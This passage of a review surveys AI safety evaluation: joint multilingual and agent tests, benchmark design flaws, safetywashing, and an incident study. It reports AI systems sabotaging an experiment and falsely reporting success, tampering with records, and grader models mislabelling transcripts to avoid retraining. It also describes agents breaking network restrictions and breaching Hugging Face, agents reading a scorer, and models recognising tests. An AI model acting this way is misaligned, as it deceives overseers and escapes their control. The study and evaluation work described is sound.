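Annotators who spoke each language exposed the automated grader's errors. The grader disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. They usually disagreed when an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the sample would need. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human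 annotator rejected it as encouragement.

Local reviewers also found faults in the prompts. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as under copyright. The Canadian team, which was judging the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would be doing nothing wrong.

This exercise involved less replication than the number of participants might suggest. Singapore ran the tests, and the others translated prompts and judged answers, although Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently. The published figures come from a single run per language, with extra runs in a few languages to check consistency. Most languages also had few annotators.

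### Joint tests of agents

The third exercise moved from chat models to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages that tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, and some were vague enough that a careless agent might, for example, email private data to the wrong person.

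Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. An agent could also fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, on the vague tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, roughly 30% of the harmless tasks ended in this kind of technical failure.

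Agents were harder to grade than chat models. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two automated graders disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. These rates are as large as most of the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The graders were also more lenient than the annotators in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so comparing languages by the graders' verdicts alone would have made the Mandarin results look worse than they were. Human verdicts also varied, with some annotators forcing every case into pass or fail and others more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge.

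In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each exercise. They then varied one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, although the pilot might have led one to expect large effects. The choice of benchmark had a much larger effect, because both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

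The models also differed in how they failed. Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate. Model F tended to end its attempts early.

On 57% of the Intercode exercises, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The figure for Model E was 49%. Repeating the attempts was worthwhile because a single attempt could have recorded any of those exercises as either solved or failed. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a laboratory with a limited budget could probably stop at about five attempts per exercise and spend the rest on more exercises.

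### AILuminate and its hidden prompts

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that was already known for benchmarks of computing speed. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the consortium's safety benchmark. Its 12 categories of hazard include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

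Developers can test their systems on about 12,000 practice prompts, while MLCommons keeps a similar number hidden for official grading. This arrangement resembles the common task method that speech researchers adopted in the 1980s, with a neutral scorer and concealed test data. It also guards against contamination better than the other two arrangements.

A group of automated graders flags answers that break the rules, and MLCommons compares the share of such answers with that of a reference system based on small, openly available models. A system is rated "Good" if its share is half to one and a half times the reference's, "Very Good" if it is lower, "Fair" if it is higher but no more than three times the reference's, and "Poor" if it is above that. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violations, regardless of the reference's share.

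If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, "Good" covers 1% to 3%. Such wide bands suit a buyer comparing products because they stop people from reading too much into tiny differences. They are much less useful to a researcher, since a training method could halve a model's violations from 2.8% to 1.4% without changing its grade.

The first public results from the MLCommons benchmark, in December 2024, covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others, but not xAI's Grok. Version 1.0 does not test agents, and it sends each prompt separately, so it would miss the failures that Anthropic's auditor found late in a conversation. MLCommons has since added a French version and a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

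The benchmark has been useful for more than its official grades. The government institutes could use its prompts in their multilingual exercise because MLCommons had released some of them and documented what counts as an acceptable answer.

### What outside testers can catch

An outsider may think of situations that a developer has not tried. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI into simulated workplaces and ran each scenario 20 times per model. The work was part of Anthropic's fellows programme, and one co-author is at UK AISI.

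In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment its team is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of the 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone to plan. Several of the other 11 models in this scenario interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, and it did so only once.

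In another scenario, a founder is closing his company and wants to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

A model with zero failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues had also refined the first scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the second mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They warn that the results are not a ranking, for the same reason that the results from OpenAI's replayed prompts were not. The findings are better evidence that a failure exists than that one model is worse than another. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, its output also mentioned that the situation might be a test, so its behaviour in real work could differ.

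A reader might also wonder whether a project at Anthropic would be fair to Anthropic's competitors. Lynch and colleagues published all the transcripts from these scenarios, so Google or DeepSeek can check the verdicts. They also used an outside grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which marked 13 of its own 20 runs as tampering.

The same project gives a stronger reason to use graders from more than one developer. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. They asked various models to label whether it had complied. The right label was always "non-compliant", but they also told the graders in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and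 Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% of the time, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would have this effect instead, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct labels were the same, so the stated consequence must have influenced the verdicts. A stricter definition of compliance also cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to give a label.

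The experiment shows that when a developer checks its models with another of its own models, the errors can lean in one direction. Running the same grader more often would only repeat those errors, whereas a grader from another company has a better chance of exposing them. The experiment does not show that Claude misgraded the 2025 exchange, where the task was different. The transcripts also concern matters on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand, and other developers' models may have blind spots of their own that nobody looked for.

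### The cost of joint testing and the case for a common record

The companies disagreed somewhat about how hard the exchange had been. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought more standard software would make another round easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination takes substantial logistical effort and often requires expertise in an unfamiliar model. They thought publishing test materials for any developer or outside evaluator to use would scale better.

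Joint work is also slow. Before the two reports came out in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so the reports covered models that the companies had already begun to replace. For the government exercises, the main burden was labour. The three institutes in the pilot met every week. For the agent tests, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools into eight languages. The tools were especially awkward to translate, because changing a name in a task but not in the matching tool could make the agent fail. People then had to judge about 2,800 resulting records for two models in nine languages.

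Much of this effort goes into finding out what somebody else did. Every Evaluation Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, is meant to reduce this work with a common file format for results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings and the score. It can also include results for individual test items. Converters translate the output of popular testing programs into the format, so laboratories do not have to switch software.

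With such records, anyone could have seen that the three SQuAD2.0 scores came from different prompts. The GSM8K error would have been harder to find from a summary, because the institutes had to read the model's answers to discover that a program was misreading them. So the item-by-item results are worth the trouble, but publishing them can reveal the questions in a hidden test. UK AISI's account of the network's 2026 meeting describes a Canadian proposal to address this, in which evaluators would publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material and anything that would contaminate the test.

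Even official documents can misreport basic facts about a test. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reverses the two models. A shared record attached to both documents would let readers quickly check which version is correct.

The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026. The guidance advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and tracking results. It does not cover tests of agents, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a page introducing the guidance from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes had more trouble agreeing on what counts as a pass in agent tests than in any other kind.

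### Why these exercises say little about safety methods

All three arrangements mainly compare models, and none was designed to find out which safety method works. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the agent exercise focused on improving testing methods rather than ranking models, but these methods measure safety rather than produce it.

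OpenAI's report shows that an interest in comparing models can easily displace a comparison of methods. In one of its tests, a model acts as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, while a student tries to talk it into doing so. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which contains instructions that rank above the user's. With such a message, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Developers could act on that finding because it shows how one safeguard affects a given model. But the Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main results to keep the comparison between companies fair.

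The exchange also included a few comparisons of Claude models with reasoning on and off. In one jailbreak test, the models did better with it off. That result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o, which also differ in many other ways.

To test a safety method through an exchange like this one, each company would have to supply the same model with and without the method. It would have to pay to train the extra version and trust a competitor with a model that lacks one of its protections. Both companies have already shown some of this trust by relaxing external filters for the 2025 tests.

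## When a good benchmark score is not evidence of safety

Several laboratories can run the same benchmark, get the same scores and still agree on the wrong answer, because the benchmark measures something other than safety. R-Judge, the test that asks models to label records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, has a scoring rule that allows this. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated the score of a program that never reads the records and always answers "unsafe". If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, the program's precision is $\pi$ and its recall is 1, so

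$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Any laboratory that repeated the test would get much the same ranking. In this case, the problem is easy to fix by averaging a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones. The program would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

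### Whether safety scores measure capability

When a company trains a larger model and its score on a safety benchmark goes up, the company may announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, and tried to measure which benchmarks make this possible.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. If $B$ is the table of scores, with one row per model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then

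$$\text{capability score of model } i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two "alignment" benchmarks looked like capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability, according to *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*,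 a forum post about the paper. Ren and colleagues concluded that designers should publish this correlation with every new safety benchmark. The post urges researchers to work on safety problems that making models larger does not solve.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are easy to criticize as safety benchmarks because they measure whether people like an answer, and people like competent answers. A safety gain can still be real when the score correlates highly with general capability. A more capable model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses is safer in that respect. But if the score would have risen with scale anyway, its rise is not evidence that a safety method worked.

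### What the correlation can and cannot show

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues studied a similar question using newer models and tests closer to what most people mean by safety. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam questions, and resistance to misuse with 50 forbidden prompts, each disguised by three published jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and resistance to misuse was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 (interval +0.03 to +0.60) when they extended the study to 41. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. The correlation between capability and this avoidance went from −0.44 to −0.16 as they added models. For the six developers with at least four models each, the correlations were as follows.

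| Developer | Models | Capability and jailbreak resistance | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

This does not refute the 2024 safetywashing argument, because Wang and colleagues used different safety tests and a narrower measure of capability. One of their results fits the argument well. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at +0.71. That makes sense, because a model has to understand a record to spot the danger in it, whereas it can refuse a request for a bomb recipe without knowing much chemistry. Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability therefore depends on the task.

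The figures for single developers are also very weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. A small sample had already misled Wang and colleagues once. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to be worse at resisting harmful tasks on AgentHarm (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

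Pooling models from different developers creates another problem, because the pooled correlation between capability and safety can differ from the correlation within each company. In an invented example, developer A's three models are all less capable and safer than developer B's three, but within each company the more capable models are safer. The correlation is +1 within each company and −0.54 across all six models. A pooled correlation near zero could therefore hide a strong relationship that differs from company to company.

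A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability. It is better evidence if scores on two safety tests still correlate after controlling for capability. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test had a correlation of +0.72 after this adjustment, but both measure willingness to help with harm, and resampling the developers gave a wide interval, from +0.17 to +0.97.

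Three models in the audit had about the same capability score but avoided blackmail and leaks at very different rates: 99% for o3-mini, 70% for Grok 4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. Something other than exam knowledge explains the difference, and safety training is an obvious candidate. Correlations across finished models can't identify the cause. To do that, researchers have to train the same model with and without a given method and check that its safety scores change while its capability scores don't.

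### What most safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance. Most benchmarks use a fixed dataset (186), and most send the model a single message at a time (143). The main score in 166 of them is a pass or failure rate, and only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, so most would count an insult and a usable weapon design as one failure each.

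A fixed list of known failures is suitable for comparing two training methods, because both must be tested on the same items. It becomes a defect when someone uses the score to predict harm in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real one and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges and machines.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. This is hardly surprising, because the six were mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, and MMLU supplied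 more than half the questions. But it means that a developer can't cite the benchmarks in a typical model report as evidence about loss of control.

The format of a question can change what a score means. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites work in which safety scores shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points when researchers asked the same items as open questions instead of multiple choice. A model that must pick A, B, C or D may answer a question that it would refuse in conversation, and people with harmful intentions rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

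Some of the people who build safety benchmarks share these doubts. In interviews by Li, Tang and colleagues, one developer thought companies often publish benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that benchmarks create a false sense of safety. The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety decisions. Developers also disagreed about what to do when people label harm differently. One, who worked on a mental health benchmark, had held repeated training sessions to get clinicians to agree on what counts as harm. Another thought a benchmark should preserve such disagreement as information because stereotypes, for example, differ between countries.

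The interviewers found their five participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, which is another reason not to generalise from such a small study. Even if most companies do rely on internal tests, those tests are not necessarily better. Outsiders cannot inspect them, so researchers across the field can't use them to reach agreement.

### How a benchmark loses its value

A benchmark that starts out sound can stop being informative. Contamination is the best-known cause, and researchers sometimes introduce it themselves. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a method for training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way and tests it on SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 harmful requests. Both the benchmark and the training data drew on public datasets, and 37 of the 440 requests were also in the training data. The researchers removed these requests, along with their reworded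 versions, and scored the model on the remaining 403. If they had kept the 37 and the model had simply learned to refuse them, a true rate of harmful answers of 20% would have appeared as 18.3%, a small error that matters because many claimed improvements are also small.

This remedy is limited because the inventors of a method can search the data they added, but usually not the data somebody else used to train the original model. One of the developers in the interview study assumes that AI companies will train on any prompt he publishes, so he estimates when each dataset will expire and plans to replace it. The other four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to, mostly for lack of time, money or any sign that people were using them.

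A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the maximum and it can no longer distinguish between them. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every forbidden request when the disguise was a single well-known role-play. When scores were averaged over three different disguises, no model reached the maximum, and the scores' correlation with AgentHarm, after allowing for capability, rose from +0.50 to +0.72. The easier version had missed real differences between the models. The usual remedy is to use harder and more varied items, but the new results can't be compared with older ones unless somebody retests the old models.

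Tuning to the test can be as simple as making a model refuse more often. Thirteen models took part in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which separates two quantities that a refusal rate mixes together. One, written $d'$, is how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The other, $c$, is how much evidence of harm it needs before it refuses. In the standard model behind these measures,

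$$\text{refusals of harmful requests} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{refusals of harmless requests} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a score on the bell curve into a proportion. Changing the standing instructions affected $c$ more than $d'$. Instructions that favoured answering gave an average $c$ of 0.553, and those that favoured refusing gave 0.302. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, close to the values in the study, that change raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A benchmark with only harmful requests would record an 8-point gain in safety for a model that had become no better at recognising harm.

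The remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. XSTest does this with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that measured over-refusal depended heavily on which benchmark supplied the harmless prompts.

When a safety test breaks, it often shows no successful attacks. Few people look for a bug in such a good result, so these faults tend to go unnoticed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists the mistakes that its researchers found in their own testing software, six of which made models appear safer than they were.

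### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 open models did better than chance at sorting conversations into tests and real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Part of this skill was only recognizing format. On prompts where a test-like format no longer went with a test-like purpose, the best figure fell to 62%, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

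Nayan and colleagues also tested whether the setting changed behaviour by giving 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain versions, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt raised the stakes, so the last two averages don't establish the paper's claim that test scores overstate safety in real use. A stronger warning comes from individual models, such as a Qwen model whose compliance rose by 30 points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical.

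They propose running each request under matched framings and publishing the gap between the scores along with the scores. A large gap shows that the behaviour depends on the setting, so a score from one setting shouldn't be assumed to hold in another. One weakness of this method is that a model may take the sentence "this is a real situation" as a sign of a test. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well the leading commercial models recognise tests.

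### Open items and hidden items

Contamination and tuning are reasons to hide the test items, but hidden items are harder to check. Wang and colleagues could work out the score of the always-"unsafe" program because anyone can download R-Judge and count its labels. While doing so, they noticed that the files contain 571 records, but the published description gives 569. In the government institutes' multilingual exercise, the copyright error about *The Waste Land* came to light because the Canadian team could read the prompt. If the items had been secret, everyone else would have had to rely on the organiser to find such mistakes.

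Secret test items also become less secure with use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the developer the items, which then stay secret only if the developer keeps its promise not to store them or train on them.

AILuminate splits its prompts into a public practice set and a hidden official set, which is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can check the practice set for errors, and if the two sets are equally hard, a model that scores much better on the practice set has probably been fitted to it. The split is less useful for finding faults that appear only in the hidden set.

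Because a comparison of safety methods can end, its organisers can hide the items until every team has submitted its method, then publish the items, the answers and the verdicts for anyone to check. This is harder for a ranking of models, which has to stay usable as new models are released. Its organisers can publish old items only if they keep writing new ones.

### Whether tests foresee real failures

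In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skills at OpenAI coordinated through unintended channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, published that September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing safety tests could have predicted this. They divided the incident into four behaviours: tampering with shared systems, asking other agents for help, passing on ways around restrictions, and using those to reach outside systems. They found that standard tests do not check for most of these behaviours, and that safety researchers had not flagged them as especially worrying. Some are also fairly mild on their own. The harm came from how they combined over thousands of runs, whereas the usual test checks for one kind of misbehaviour in one run.

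Slocum and colleagues then built a simplified replica of the setting for each behaviour and ran publicly available models in it, 64 times each. Attempts to get around restrictions were very common. Requests for help from other agents were rare, but became much more frequent when the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI's own model had been trained to work with other agents, so a test of an ordinary model might have missed the behaviour.

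A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail seriously in other ways. In a task that could not be completed without internet access, the open model GLM 5.2 tried to break through the restriction in all 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in two of them but carried on both times. In 47 of the runs, it objected to making up the missing data because that would be deceptive. It would probably have scored well on an honesty benchmark. When models in the replica suspected a test, they most often guessed that it was checking whether they would invent data. In another task, some agents got hold of the scoring program, read it and adjusted their behaviour to what they thought it rewarded, so Slocum and colleagues had to exclude those runs.

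In an automated version of the search, an AI auditor built on Petri produced all four behaviours from only a general description of each. Requests for help took by far the most computing time, and letting the auditor learn from earlier attempts cut the time needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2. More computing power can therefore uncover rarer failures, provided someone has already described them.

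The researchers had those descriptions because the incident had already happened. Their replica was also simpler than the real system and used programs in place of the other agents, and safeguards against hacking kept some of the newest models out of the study. The work is good evidence that tests could have produced these behaviours if anyone had thought to look for them, but it does not show that anyone would have. Slocum and colleagues have released their code and transcripts, so other developers can add the four behaviours to their own tests.

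## What a negative result shows, with sparse autoencoders as the example

Strictly speaking, a negative result is sound evidence against an expected claim, but several other outcomes are easy to mistake for one. Slocum and colleagues, for example, set out to make models misbehave in their replica of the Hugging Face incident, and they succeeded. Many people would call that a negative result because it is bad news about the models. They would also use the term for an experiment in which a promising safety method did not help.

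### Five outcomes that people call negative

Suppose a laboratory invents a filter for harmful answers and claims that it works better than a list of banned words. A fair and sufficiently large test might show that the filter blocks no more harmful answers than the list does. That would be a negative result for the claim that the filter beats its baseline, the list. Both might still block half of all harmful answers.

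In a failed replication, another laboratory repeats the test and does not find the advantage that the inventors reported. The original result may have been luck, or the other laboratory may have made a mistake, as Singapore's institute did when its software misread GSM8K answers. Until someone finds the cause, a failed replication is a reason to doubt the claim but not to reject it.

A tester might instead find a disguised request that gets instructions for a nerve agent past the filter. This is bad news for the laboratory, but the tester was looking for a weakness and found one. A single verified case proves that the weakness exists, though not that the filter is worse than the list, since the same disguise might also get past the list.

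A test with only 20 requests will usually be inconclusive, because its result will be consistent both with the filter being much better than the list and with it being slightly worse.

Finally, the study may be invalid. If the automated grader counts every answer that contains a warning as blocked, the scores are not evidence for or against the filter. Adding more requests would not help until the laboratory fixes the grader.

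### Why finding no difference does not prove that none exists

Researchers often compare two methods, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the methods are equally good. How far the data support that conclusion depends on the test's power.

In the invented experiment on refusal training, adding explanations to the training examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 15%. Suppose the researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that the explanations have this effect and that they do nothing. If they do nothing, her test will find no significant difference 95% of the time. If they work, it will miss the effect with a probability of one minus its power. After a test that finds no significant difference, the probability that the explanations work is therefore

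$$\frac{1-\text{power}}{(1-\text{power})+0.95}$$

With 100 requests, the power is about 15%, and the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. With 400 requests it falls to 36%, and with 900 it falls to 17%. She learned almost nothing from the smallest test, although all three results would appear in a paper as "no significant difference".

Power describes a test before anyone runs it. Once the data are in, an equivalence test can show whether any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose she would not use the explanations for a gain of less than 3 percentage points. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −3 and +3. The usual test uses 90% because it checks each end separately, with a 5% risk of error at each. The table shows four possible outcomes,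 treating the two sets of answers as independent.

| Requests per version | Harmful answers, old and new method | 90% interval for the improvement, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% and 20% | −4.7 to +4.7 | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 20% and 19.5% | −1.0 to +2.0 | No difference large enough to matter |
| 4,000 | 20% and 15% | +3.6 to +6.4 | A worthwhile improvement |
| 40,000 | 20% and 19% | +0.5 to +1.5 | A real improvement, but too small to matter |

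In the first row, the two methods got identical scores, but the test can't rule out a worthwhile difference in either direction. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant, but the result is evidence that the new method isn't worth adopting. These conclusions depend heavily on the margin, so she should choose it before she sees the data. Someone who chose a margin of 10 points afterwards could call all four pairs equivalent.

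### What a sparse autoencoder is

The clearest recent dispute over negative results in AI safety concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for inspecting what happens inside a language model. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret the list directly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites this list in a form that people might be able to read. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

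$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are numbers that the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt list, the second counts the nonzero entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The SAE therefore has to describe each piece of text with a few entries out of many thousands. Researchers call these entries features and hope each one stands for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

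The SAE is trained without a preset list of concepts. Once it is trained, a language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. If the features matched the real concepts of the model being studied, developers could watch for a feature that signals deception, or steer the model by turning a feature up or down. The most ambitious hope was a complete list of everything a model represents, which inspectors could search for dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

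Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. For years, researchers mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations. In early 2025, three groups instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

### AxBench compares ways to detect and steer concepts

The first of these comparisons, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained for these models. Unlike most safety benchmarks, AxBench keeps the model fixed and varies the method.

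In the detection test, each method had to distinguish passages that contain a concept from passages that do not. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In the steering test, each method had to make a model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

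| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) | Share of concepts steered better than by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
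| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The last column counts ties as half.

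Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, steered better than the SAE on almost every concept. The SAE was worse at detecting concepts than a program that counts words. Wu and colleagues had invented the ReFT-r1 method, so they had some interest in showing that SAEs could be beaten, but prompting and LoRA also steered better than their own method.

The SAE may have scored low on detection either because it had no good feature for the concept or because it had one under the wrong label. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain much of the gap in detection, but steering did not improve. The researchers acknowledged that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this at least partly explained the SAE's results.

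AxBench also shows that a baseline can be strong on one task and weak on another. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Detection scores for the top three methods did not differ significantly.

### A test on 113 datasets

A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more thoroughly, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They trained simple detectors on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, compared them with five standard methods that read the activations directly, and repeated the main tests on a Llama model.

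They tested whether a researcher who already has the five standard methods would gain anything by adding an SAE as a sixth. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and only that method's score on separate test data counts. If they had instead tried many SAEs and reported the best test score, an SAE could have won by luck alone. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick the SAE on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score if it sometimes wins on the validation data by luck.

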